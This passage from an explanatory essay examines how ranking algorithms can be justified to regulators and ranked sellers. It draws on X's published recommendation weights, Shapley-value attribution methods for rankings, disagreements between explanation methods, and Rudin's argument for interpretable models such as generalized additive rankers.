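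A person chose the weight of 5 and can defend it by its purpose, since the company wants conversation and replies are conversation. Others can dispute that, as they could with the hotel designer's hand-set weights. The 0.04 is a prediction that no person chose, and the most anyone can say for it is that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 4% of the posts it gives a 4% chance of a reply get one.

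The defence of the outer weights depends on this accuracy. If the network doubled every predicted chance of a reply, the effect would be the same as if the company had doubled the weight of replies. An operator could then truthfully publish a weight of 5 while the feed ranked posts as if the weight were 10.

The outer weights also apply to readers' actions rather than to features of the post. An author can learn from them that X wants replies, but not whether the topic, the wording or a small following held the post back. That depends on the predictor's internal workings, and X can defend the predictor only by its accuracy.

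### What X has published

X has released its recommendation code several times, and the releases differ a good deal in how much of each layer they reveal.

| Release | Weights on predicted actions | Learned predictors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published separately from the main code | Training code, but no trained models |
| January 2026 | Removed | Code only |
| May 2026 | Named, without their values | A small demonstration model |
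| August 2026 | Published | A ranker that outsiders can run, according to X |

In 2023 the predictor was a neural network with about 48 million parameters. Hootsuite's *Twitter reveals how its recommendation algorithm works* quotes Twitter as saying it trained the network "to optimize for positive engagement". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan judged the table of weights the most important part of the release. A like counted for 0.5, a reply for 13.5, a reply that the post's author then engaged with for 75, and a report for −369. Twitter withheld the trained models and their data, which Narayanan attributed to privacy, so nobody outside the company could check whether the predictions were accurate. According to Social Media Today, the company had promised to keep the code up to date but didn't.

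PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the system X published on 20 January 2026 uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, adapted from the Grok-1 model. X (2026) writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and that the transformer learns relevance from what each user has liked, replied to and shared. According to Dataconomy, X left the weights out of this release, citing "security reasons". Dataconomy also quotes the researcher John Thickstun's warning that decisions are moving beyond what even X's own engineers understand. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the May release also left out the file defining more than sixty named settings, including the weights for likes and reports.

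Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X released the working weights on 13 August 2026. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that outsiders could run the ranker themselves. Thickstun's warning still applies to the predictions. But X's engineers clearly chose what to predict and how much each action should count, and they could have published those choices in January. This supports Kroll's point that this kind of secrecy is a decision.

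Even the chosen weights are harder to justify than they look. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which traces the ranking through the August code, points out that the weights also correct for how often people do each thing. Copying a link had a weight of 20, 40 times that of a like, but this doesn't mean that X valued it 40 times as much. For the holiday photo above, the like contributes 0.10 to the score and copying the link only 0.02. A regulator who wanted a reason for the 20 would need X to separate the part that reflects value from the part that reflects rarity. Twitter's explanation of the 2023 weights, reproduced in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, had the same two parts. The company first set the weights so that each action contributed about equally, and then "periodically adjusted the weights to optimize for platform metrics". This explains where the weights came from, but not which metrics Twitter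 used or why users should care about them.

Some other hand-set numbers are easier to defend. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, which stops one account from filling the feed. When two people follow each other, the weight of a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20, which makes sense if the aim is to encourage conversation between people who know each other.

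By Loi and colleagues' standard, X does best on translation, since it has published the formula and the weights. On performance, X's description of the May release lists the actions that the model predicts but gives no figures for how accurately it predicts them. Running the ranker at home wouldn't show its accuracy without records of what readers went on to do. On consistency, readers have to rely on X's assurance that the running system matches the public code unless outsiders check it. Elon Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to do so, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

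The weights also keep changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* records four changes to the weight for "not interested", from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a release after 24 November. The penalty grew by more than a quarter relative to the weight for copying a link, which stayed at 20. But it fell relative to the weight of a like, from about 86 likes to 79, because that weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Publishing each new value lets outsiders notice such changes, though it doesn't give them the reasons that Loi and colleagues ask for.

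### Purposes that fit any weighting

In a 2019 post for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, Twitter's engineers said the timeline's core function was "to serve the public conversation". Meta says it generally ranks posts higher when it predicts they will provide "more value for you". Nobody could object to either aim, which is a large part of the problem with them. In Twitter's ranking, a reply was worth 27 likes in 2023 and 10 in August 2026. Both weights serve the public conversation, and so would 3 or 100. A purpose compatible with all of these weights can't be the reason for choosing any one of them.

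Loi and colleagues have a partial reply. They admit that a goal can be translated into mathematics in more than one way. For example, an airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing could count everyone who brings in no revenue for a year, or only those who also stop flying, since some people fly on free tickets. They say the airline should publish its definition and its reasons for choosing it. If an operator gives no reason for its translation, they hold that the model's decisions aren't justified even provisionally. So "the public conversation" would not satisfy them without an argument for why replies serve that purpose and why they should have a weight of something like 5.

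A purpose does some work once it can tell success from an imitation of success, and X's recent changes include an example. Some posts fish for replies, and an accurate predictor will correctly expect people to reply to them. According to Mick, X now labels such posts, and X's description of the label states that predicted replies "are not counted" in ranking them. The exclusion makes no sense if the purpose is to collect replies, but it makes good sense if the purpose is conversation and replies are only a sign of it. (One switch for this rule isn't in the public code, so Mick can't confirm that it is live.)

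The hotel site could sharpen its own purpose in the same way. "Good value for travellers" excludes almost nothing. The site could instead state that travellers who book from the first page will rate the value of their stay at least as highly as travellers who see a list sorted by price and reviews alone, and that commission will decide the order only between hotels that are otherwise tied. This version specifies who should benefit, measures the benefit by something other than the revenue the model was trained on, and provides a rival ranking for comparison. It also restricts the use of commission, and the refitted weights break that restriction because hotel A was ahead of hotel B before commission was added.

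The site's operator should commit to all this before seeing the results. Otherwise it can try a dozen measures and claim that its purpose was whichever one the model did well on. The sharper statement still wouldn't determine every weight, and many models might pass. A regulator could reasonably accept that if the operator can name some weightings its purpose rules out.

### Legitimate aims and unacceptable means

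A model may meet a precise, legitimate purpose in a way that nobody should accept. Kroll discusses COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. Its designers required that a given score mean the same risk of rearrest for everyone, which sounds fair. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll points out that this disparity follows mathematically from the design requirement combined with different arrest rates. The system met its designers' requirement, and it took an outside audit to reveal the disparity.

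Loi and colleagues deal with such cases by building limits into the goal. The stadium's system must catch terrorists and also make errors at equal rates across races and sexes, and the vendor must publish results for both requirements. This works for harms that somebody anticipated and can count. It also works without knowing which inputs caused an unequal error rate, which is useful because a postcode can stand in for race even when the model isn't given race.

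Kroll's treatment of credit scoring goes further, perhaps further than this view allows. A model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, and the correlation might be strong. Kroll says the lender should still reject the model, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and borrowers could just dress up. That seems right, but the lender would first have to know that the model relies on clothing, and it can't learn that from a good repayment record. So for Kroll, proof of fitness already includes some inquiry into which factors the model uses.

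EU discrimination law has a test that fits this problem. When a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whoever uses it must show that the aim is legitimate and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Necessity is difficult to claim for a learned ranker because many different models can do the job equally well. If the hotel site could have released another model that served travellers just as well and relied less on commission, it can't tell the owner of hotel A that good value required the one it chose. Making that comparison requires measuring how much each model relies on commission.

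## The view that each factor's contribution must be shown: feature attribution

Feature attribution is meant to provide that measurement. Its supporters can cite Article 5, since a marketplace can't give reasons for the relative importance of its main parameters until it knows what that importance is.

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) describes a case that proof of fitness could easily miss. Two models rank job applicants about equally well, and both consider the applicant's university. One uses it to convert grades from different marking schemes to a common scale. The other has learned to favour graduates of one university and mark down graduates of another. An employer can't tell from performance figures which model to release, but might be able to tell from a measure of how much the university counts, and in which searches.

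### Sharing out a score

The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how players should divide what they have earned together when some of them contribute more in a group than alone. Applied to a ranking model, the method treats the factors as players and divides the score among them.

Suppose a hotel's price alone would raise its score by 0.3 above some starting point, its reviews alone would raise it by 0.2, and the two together raise it by 0.7. The extra 0.2 comes from the combination, perhaps because travellers trust a low price only when the reviews are good. Shapley's method divides up the total by adding the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the score.

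| Order | Price adds | Reviews add |
|---|---|---|
| Price first, then reviews | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Reviews first, then price | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | **0.4** | **0.3** |

For *m* factors, the share of factor *i* is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *S* runs over every set of factors that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the factors in *S* are present. The right-hand bracket is the change in score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the proportion of the *m*! possible orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. With two factors, price comes first in one order and second in the other, so 0.3 and 0.5 each get a weight of one half.

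Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, list four conditions, or axioms, that the Shapley value meets and no other rule does:

- Efficiency, also called completeness: the shares add up to the whole change in the score, as 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 0.7.
- Missingness: a factor that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two factors that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
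- Monotonicity: if a factor adds at least as much to every combination in one model as in another, its share in the first model is at least as large.

An operator who accepts these conditions has no discretion over how to split the credit, which should appeal to a regulator. But the operator can still choose *v*, and most of the problems with attribution start with that choice.

### Compared with what?

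A network built for three inputs can't run on two, so "removing" a factor means replacing its value with one from somewhere else. SHAP, the usual version of Shapley's method in machine learning, takes the replacements from a *baseline*, which may be a single reference case or a sample of past data. The refitted hotel formula shows how much the shares depend on the baseline. Because the formula is a plain sum, a factor's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the hotel's value and the baseline value. These are the shares for hotel B under three baselines. The second baseline is an invented average hotel with values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2.

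| Baseline | Price fit | Reviews | Commission | Total to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every factor | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| An average hotel | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Hotel A | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Commission is the smallest contributor in the top row but supplies more than half the total in the middle row. All three rows are correct and come from a formula anyone can read, so the ambiguity isn't caused by the opacity of neural networks. The owner of hotel A presumably wants the bottom row. A site that preferred not to discuss commission could publish the top row without stating anything false.

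Article 5 covers the ranking in general, so the site would have to average the sizes of the shares over many hotels and searches. The choice of baseline would still affect the result. A network like Airbnb's, with 195 inputs, has more than 10^58 possible combinations of inputs, so the site would also have to estimate the shares. SHAP software does this by trying a sample of the combinations.

### Explaining an order

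A method that explains one hotel's score can miss why the hotel ranks where it does, because its rank also depends on its rivals. LISTEN, which ter Hoeve and colleagues built in 2018 for the Dutch news service Blendle, was an early attempt to deal with this. It changed one feature of one article at a time, ranked the list again and measured how much the order changed, giving more weight to changes near the top. It then used the features that changed the order most as the explanation.

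LISTEN took about 30 seconds per article, so the team trained a neural network to imitate it. The network matched LISTEN's output 98.7% of the time and took a millisecond. Blendle then ran a fourteen-day trial. Half the readers saw the network's explanations, and half saw rule-of-thumb ones, such as that they often read about a topic, that might have had nothing to do with the ranking. The two groups' reading didn't differ significantly. Blendle was pleased, since it didn't want explanations to change what people read, but a regulator might be concerned that readers gave no sign of noticing whether their explanations were true.

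Two of the team's decisions would cause problems at the hotel site. They changed features one at a time because Blendle had made sure its features were uncorrelated, but a hotel's price and reviews tend to be correlated. They also showed readers only the features that had pushed an article up, while the owner of hotel A wants to know what pushed it down. Builders of such tools have rarely had people like this owner in mind. *A Design Space for Explainable Ranking and Ranking Models* (Al Hazwani, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) lists end users, data analysts and model developers as the three main groups who need rankings explained, but not regulators or the sellers being ranked.

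Heuss and colleagues apply Shapley's method to the order itself. Their method, RankingSHAP, gives every item in the list the same baseline value for a factor, ranks the items again, and measures how well the new order agrees with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders agree on every pair of items and −1 when they disagree on every pair. A factor's share is the average amount it adds to that agreement. For hotels A and B, with a tie counted as 0, the calculation can be done by hand.

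| Factors left in | B's lead over A | Agreement with the real order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Price fit | −0.12 | −1 |
| Reviews | 0.06 | 1 |
| Commission | 0.09 | 1 |
| Price fit and reviews | −0.06 | −1 |
| Price fit and commission | −0.03 | −1 |
| Reviews and commission | 0.15 | 1 |
| All three | 0.03 | 1 |

Averaging over the six possible orders of adding the factors gives price fit a share of −1 and gives reviews and commission +1 each. Commission added 1.5 times as much to B's score as reviews did, but the two contributed equally to its rank because B needed both to overtake A.

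To test the method, Heuss and colleagues wrote a biased hiring model and ran searches on it. In one search every applicant met the job's minimum requirements, so the requirements couldn't have affected the order. RankingSHAP gave them a share of about zero, while ordinary SHAP, which explains each score separately, still rated them highly. The team also used two public search datasets with 46 and 136 features. RankingSHAP misplaced the three most important features by an average of 0.1 places on the smaller dataset and 0.7 on the larger, compared with 2.7 and 24.1 for ordinary SHAP. Nobody knows the true shares, so the team measured both methods against a more heavily sampled estimate of the shares as RankingSHAP defines them, which favours RankingSHAP. The results show that RankingSHAP estimates those shares accurately, but not that a regulator should want them.

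Chowdhury and colleagues' method, RankSHAP, instead divides up the *quality* of the ranking, as measured by NDCG, a standard score that is higher when relevant results are near the top. They tested it by using the shares of the seven most important words to rebuild the original order. For the top ten results of a ranker based on the language model BERT, the rebuilt order had a tau of 0.59 with the original, meaning that about four in five pairs were in the right order. RankingSHAP scored 0.45 and random shares 0.12. With a hundred results, RankSHAP's score fell to 0.39. They also showed 30 people sets of five passages with bar charts of the shares and asked them to guess the order. People scored 0.56 with RankSHAP's charts, 0.52 with RankingSHAP's, and 0.23 with random charts, presumably because they could judge the passages for themselves.

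Chowdhury and colleagues say that RankingSHAP breaks all four axioms, while Heuss and colleagues say that it inherits them from SHAP. They seem to disagree partly because one team wants shares that add up to a difference in quality and the other wants shares that add up to a difference in agreement.

The choice of quality labels matters to the hotel site. If travellers' satisfaction defines quality, commission could have a large share of the order and a negative share of the quality, which would show the site that commission makes the ranking worse for travellers. The same commission will appear to improve the ranking if the site takes its labels from revenue. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that labels inferred from clicks can also bias the shares. They describe a third method, ShaRP, which explains one item's score, its rank or its place in the top few, and is closest to what a hotelier would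 ask for.

Instead of dividing a score among features, an operator could train a readable model to copy the opaque one. Singh and Anand (2018) tried this on Microsoft search data in *Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data*. Their copy of a ranker trained on whole lists reached a tau of about 0.50 on the top ten results when it used every feature, but only 0.15 when it used just 24 features that people could easily understand. The copy of a ranker trained on pairs was closer, but the readable features still gave only 0.22. Agreement this weak makes the copy too unreliable to explain why the original ranked one page above another.

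### Disagreements between methods

SHAP's main rival, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour close to one case and reports its coefficients, and engineers often run both. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. When the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either applied an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

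*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from credit risk. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation between their orderings of those eight was only 0.43 (tau), and agreement that weak could be due to chance with so few features. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. If this pattern is common, attribution can help a marketplace name its main parameters but is less reliable for showing their relative importance, for which Article 5 requires reasons.

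Some of the variation is noise. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP both rely on random samples, so running either of them twice on the same input gives different shares (*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, 2026). An operator can reduce this noise by taking larger samples, but that wouldn't reduce the differences between types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that tree-based and linear models had systematically different attributions even when their predictions were identical. Two hotel sites could therefore rank hotels identically and still have to give their hoteliers different explanations.

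It would help to test which of two attributions is more *faithful*, meaning true of what the model computes and not merely plausible. One test removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. Another keeps only those features and measures how much of the prediction remains. The two tests can conflict, for example when a ranker receives the price twice under different names. Removing one copy changes the score little, so the first test makes that copy look unimportant, but keeping only that copy preserves much of the score, so the second makes it look decisive. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of test partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful.

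### What a share cannot reveal

Knowing that commission raised hotel B's score doesn't tell a hotelier whether paying more would raise it further, though the hotelier will probably conclude that it would. Suppose commission is the only factor, the baseline is 0.1, a hotel's commission is 0.5, and the score is 0.2 higher at 0.5 than at 0.1. The shares must add up to the difference in score, so commission's share is 0.2. That share is the same in a model where the score climbs steadily as commission rises and in one where it peaks at a commission of 0.4 and is already falling by 0.5. Paying more would raise the hotel's score in the first model but lower it in the second.

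Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general proof. The proof covers every method that is complete and *linear*, which means that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each factor's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP is one such method. Another is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case. The proof assumes that the factor can vary continuously around the case, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the type of model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, to behave one way nearby and another way at a distance. Under those conditions, someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of beating random guesses about whether raising a factor would raise the output, or whether the output responds to the factor at all.

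This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real models than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested the methods on both tasks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain slope of the model sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images. The theorem also has exceptions. All these methods give the right answer on a linear model like the hotel formula, and the slope is reliable for very small changes.

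Commission did add 0.09 to hotel B's score relative to hotel A's, and the proof doesn't make such attributions false. But it rules out treating that number as a forecast, which is how most hoteliers would want to use it. To get a forecast, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and rerunning the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can reveal whether a reasonably smooth model responds to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a success rate above 90%.

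Correlated factors cause a different problem, because their ranking can change when the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a lender whose data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which carry much the same information. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed may produce models that predict equally well, one relying more on income and the other on the ratio. A ranking that is true of each model must therefore change with the seed. Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated factors can be faithful, stable under retraining and free of ties. They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. The main reason on a lender's refusal notices could depend on the seed.

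Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the shares and report ties where the factors can't be separated. This gives a steadier answer, but it describes a typical model and not the one that ranked hotel A. The hotel site could mostly fix this by running all 25 models and ranking hotels by their average score, because a hotel's Shapley shares under the averaged model are the averages of its shares under the separate models. This would take more computing. A site that keeps a single model can still describe it truthfully, but it may have to rewrite the description after retraining and give sellers 15 days' notice each time.

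### When the operator chooses the method

In the Trivago case, experts for opposing sides put the importance of price at about half and at about 1%. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such gaps should be expected when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it want different things. For example, a bank that has refused a loan doesn't want to give the applicant grounds for a complaint, and it chooses the attribution method, the method's settings, the exact model and the reference data.

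Any one of these can be enough. In a toy example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues explained the same decision by the same model twice, and nearly all the credit moved from one feature to the other when they changed the reference data from one group to everybody. On a medical dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. These are small demonstrations and don't show how often companies exploit this freedom. An operator can also deliberately produce misleading attributions. Even if the operator chooses honestly, an outsider would struggle to object, because there is no correct attribution to compare the chosen one with.

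Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the operator's explanations and test the system directly. They accept that attributions are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers look for faults in their own model.

### What defenders can say

Most of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things, and a regulator could decide which it wants measured. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sorts the methods by their underlying mathematical choices and proposes a checklist for reporting those choices. A rule could go further and require every booking site to use the same method, with the average hotel in the same search as the baseline. The resulting numbers would depend partly on convention, as a company's profit depends on how fast its accountants write off assets such as furniture. Investors can still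 compare companies' profits because the accountants follow common rules.

Grouping the factors also helps. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributing a result to single features can fail even for very simple functions when some features are correlated, and shows that attributing it to groups of features can avoid this failure. The hotel site could combine the nightly rate, the discount and the cleaning fee into "price". It would then matter little which of the three the latest model relied on, and hoteliers would probably find the list easier to read.

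Heuss and colleagues accept that a share means little in isolation and recommend comparing shares across searches. In their hiring example, the minimum requirements usually mattered a great deal. In one search, however, they hardly mattered and the university mattered a lot, and that search included an applicant from the favoured university who didn't meet the requirements. An employer who noticed the change would know to examine that search.

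These replies work best for modest claims. An attribution with a fixed method and sensible groups can support a statement that price and commission are among the main parameters, or show a site's own staff that commission's contribution has grown since the last release. It is weak support for a statement that commission counts for exactly 30% of the ranking, and a poor guide for a hotelier deciding whether to pay more commission.

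### From a share to a reason

Even if the site, the regulator and the owner of hotel A all accept the figure of 30%, the owner will ask why it isn't 10%. The site can't answer that from the attribution, which describes the finished model and would be the same whether the site had set out to serve travellers or to put pressure on hotels. Bordt and colleagues quote the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who holds that data protection law requires "the justification of such decision-making rather than an explanation" of its heuristics.

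Judging the ranking by commission's share requires a view about what commission ought to do. A share of 30% is good evidence that a site has broken a promise to use commission only to separate hotels that are otherwise tied, but it may be consistent with an announcement that hotels can pay for a better place. Even a rough measurement is useful for showing that a stated reason is untrue, though it can't supply the reason itself.

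A large share isn't even suspicious in itself, as the hiring model shows. RankingSHAP attributed more weight than usual to the university in two searches: the one with the favoured applicant, and one that compared applicants with American, German and Dutch grades. The best mark is 1 in Germany and 10 in the Netherlands, so those grades can't be interpreted without knowing where they came from. The extra weight came from favouritism in the first search and from interpreting grades correctly in the second. Heuss and colleagues could distinguish the two because they had written the model themselves.

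## The view that only a readable model can be justified

The strictest of the four views holds that every operator should be able to read its model the way Heuss and colleagues could read theirs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should train a model that people can read instead of training an opaque one and then trying to explain it.

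### Rudin's argument

Rudin holds that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, the operator could use the explanation as a readable model and discard the opaque one. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a refused applicant can't tell whether the one they received is right. This is a strong objection to readable copies like Singh and Anand's. It is weaker against Shapley shares, which aren't meant to imitate the model, though Rudin would call many such outputs summaries or trends rather than explanations.

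A copy can also match the model's results while relying on different factors. Rudin thinks this happened with the COMPAS risk score. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may not use race at all, and the link could arise because race is correlated with age and criminal history. (ProPublica's finding about unequal error rates doesn't depend on that formula.)

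Rudin calls it a "myth" that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data that come in columns with clear meanings, such as income or number of past arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about the data. Correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

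COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A computer found these rules by minimising

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. So the person who sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for brevity, and can be asked to defend that decision.

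Rudin proposes two rules that legislators could adopt. The first would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Neither rule is law for rankings, although the French ruling on self-revising algorithms imposes a similar requirement on public bodies.

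The existence of many equally good models helps Rudin, because it improves the chance that one of them is readable.

### Readable but strange

Suppose the hotel site adopts a readable ranker and finds that it ranks hotels with seven photographs above otherwise identical hotels with twelve. Nobody knows the reason for this rule, even though everyone can see it.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two complaints that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too numerous, complex and entangled for anyone to follow. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but can't make sense of why they hold. A readable model solves only the first problem, because readability restricts the form of a rule but not its content.

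Selbst and Barocas take an example from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who described a real American credit-scoring system from around the 1970s. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had been there between six months and a year and five months got 30, and the next group got 27. Nobody could get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use this to illustrate complexity, but the rule for this one factor takes only a few seconds to read. An applicant would want to know why somebody who has just moved in is a better risk than somebody who has been there for two years. There may have been a good statistical reason, but it isn't in the table.

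Rudin's own models mostly avoid this problem because of how their inputs were chosen, as Selbst and Barocas explain. In the work on predicting reoffending, the researchers used only factors with an obvious connection to the outcome. If they had started with strange factors, they could have produced a model that was short, accurate and baffling. Much of the justification therefore came from people choosing the inputs before training began.

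Readability makes a bad reason easier to catch. Rudin mentions a parole score from 1928 that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A reader can see and challenge those factors immediately, whereas the same prejudice inside a network could go unnoticed for years. Selbst and Barocas accept that intuition can catch obviously bad rules. They worry about patterns that are real but seem neither right nor wrong, since much of machine learning's purpose is to find such patterns. An operator could ban every factor that lacks a familiar explanation, but familiar explanations can be false, and true causes can be just as surprising as correlations.

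For the strange cases, they recommend looking at how people developed the model, including which alternatives they rejected and what constrained them, and asking for documents that record this. That is close to what Kroll asks for. So even an operator with a perfectly readable ranker may have to rely partly on the most permissive view to justify it.

### A ranker made of curves

A *generalized additive model* gives each factor its own curve and adds up the heights. The curve for price, for instance, might fall slowly up to €100 a night and steeply after that. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, adapted the method to ranking at Google. Their simplest version is

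score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

where x₁ might be the price, x₂ the distance from the traveller, and f₁ and f₂ their curves. A small neural network learns each curve. Because each network has only one input, anyone can plot its complete behaviour on a graph, which is impossible for a network like Airbnb's with 195 inputs.

The model should also be able to take account of the search itself, such as whether the traveller is using a phone. An extra curve for the device would achieve nothing, because it would add the same amount to every hotel in the list. Zhuang and colleagues instead let the context *q* set the weight on each curve:

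score = w₁(q) × f₁(x₁) + … + w_n(q) × f_n(x_n)

Here is how that might work for hotels A and B, with invented curves and weights.

| | Price | Distance | Commission | Score on a laptop | Score on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a laptop | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | | |
| Weight on a phone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | | |
| Height of A's curves | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.63** | 0.46 |
| Height of B's curves | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 | **0.68** |

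On a phone, hotel B leads by 0.22. It loses 0.09 on price but gains 0.25 on distance and 0.06 on commission. The site can work this out without choosing an attribution method or a baseline, because it is comparing two actual hotels and the score is a plain sum.

The owner of hotel A can also check on the commission curve whether paying more would raise the hotel's score. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP answers this question little better than guesswork. The training procedure never produces a negative weight, so if the curve is rising at that point, paying more can't lower the hotel's score in any search. How many places the hotel would climb still depends on its rivals.

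The weights can be as puzzling as the points for moving house. Phone users may care more about distance because they are already on the road, but that is a guess at why the model learned that weight. Zhuang and colleagues plotted the learned weights for Google's Chrome Web Store, which offers browser add-ons, and found that those for the United States and Britain were similar. They attributed this to shared language and culture, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

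An additive model also misses combinations. If travellers trust a low price only when the reviews are good, separate curves for price and reviews cannot express that. As a next step, Zhuang and colleagues suggest adding a limited number of feature pairs, each with its own joint effect. Engineers can also handle a combination before training. In the hiring example, the employer could first convert American, German and Dutch grades to one scale. Any remaining effect of the university would then appear in its own curve.

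### The cost in accuracy

Zhuang and colleagues compared their model with an opaque network on a public Microsoft dataset, where human judges rated the results of about 31,500 searches. The figures are NDCG scores out of 100, as of 2020.

| Model | Top result | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves, trained to predict each page's rating | 30.59 | 33.55 | 36.54 |
| Curves, trained to get the order right | 44.31 | 43.29 | 45.09 |
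| Opaque network | 46.64 | 45.38 | 47.31 |
| Opaque network with the curves as its inputs | **47.54** | **46.26** | **48.21** |

Making the model readable lowered its score by a little over two points, or about 5%. Choosing the wrong training objective lowered the score far more. The objective also affected how readable the curves were. When the team trained the model on order, factors with taller curves tended to matter more to ranking quality, so a reader could pick out the main factors by eye. The curves from a model trained on ratings didn't reliably show this.

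This is one comparison on one dataset, with a network design from 2019, and the gap may well be different for newer rankers. The team also tested the curves on a Yahoo dataset, but reported no results for an opaque network there. Rudin claims only that a trade-off between readability and performance isn't inevitable. The gap does count against the stronger claim that readable models never perform worse, since the Microsoft data come in columns with known meanings. Rudin also objects to comparisons on fixed data, because they leave out the improvements people make once they can read a model.

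Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share Rudin's low opinion of explanations added afterwards, which they call "fool's gold". But they think a readable model will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and that lawmakers should face the trade-off openly. Their position seems more defensible for rankings. Rudin's first proposal wouldn't restrict a search engine like the one in the table above, because its opaque network was better than the readable model. The second would require it to report how well the readable model did, so that others could judge whether two extra points were worth the opacity.

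It is also debatable whether the model in the table is readable. The Microsoft data have 136 factors, and Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. The Yahoo data have up to 700 factors, and Yahoo never disclosed what they mean, so a reader could follow each curve without knowing what it describes. Simplifying the curves helps a little. When Zhuang and colleagues replaced each curve with a few straight lines, the Yahoo scores hardly changed and the model ran about 17 times faster, but the Microsoft scores fell by another 0.9 points for the top ten results and 2.7 for the top result.

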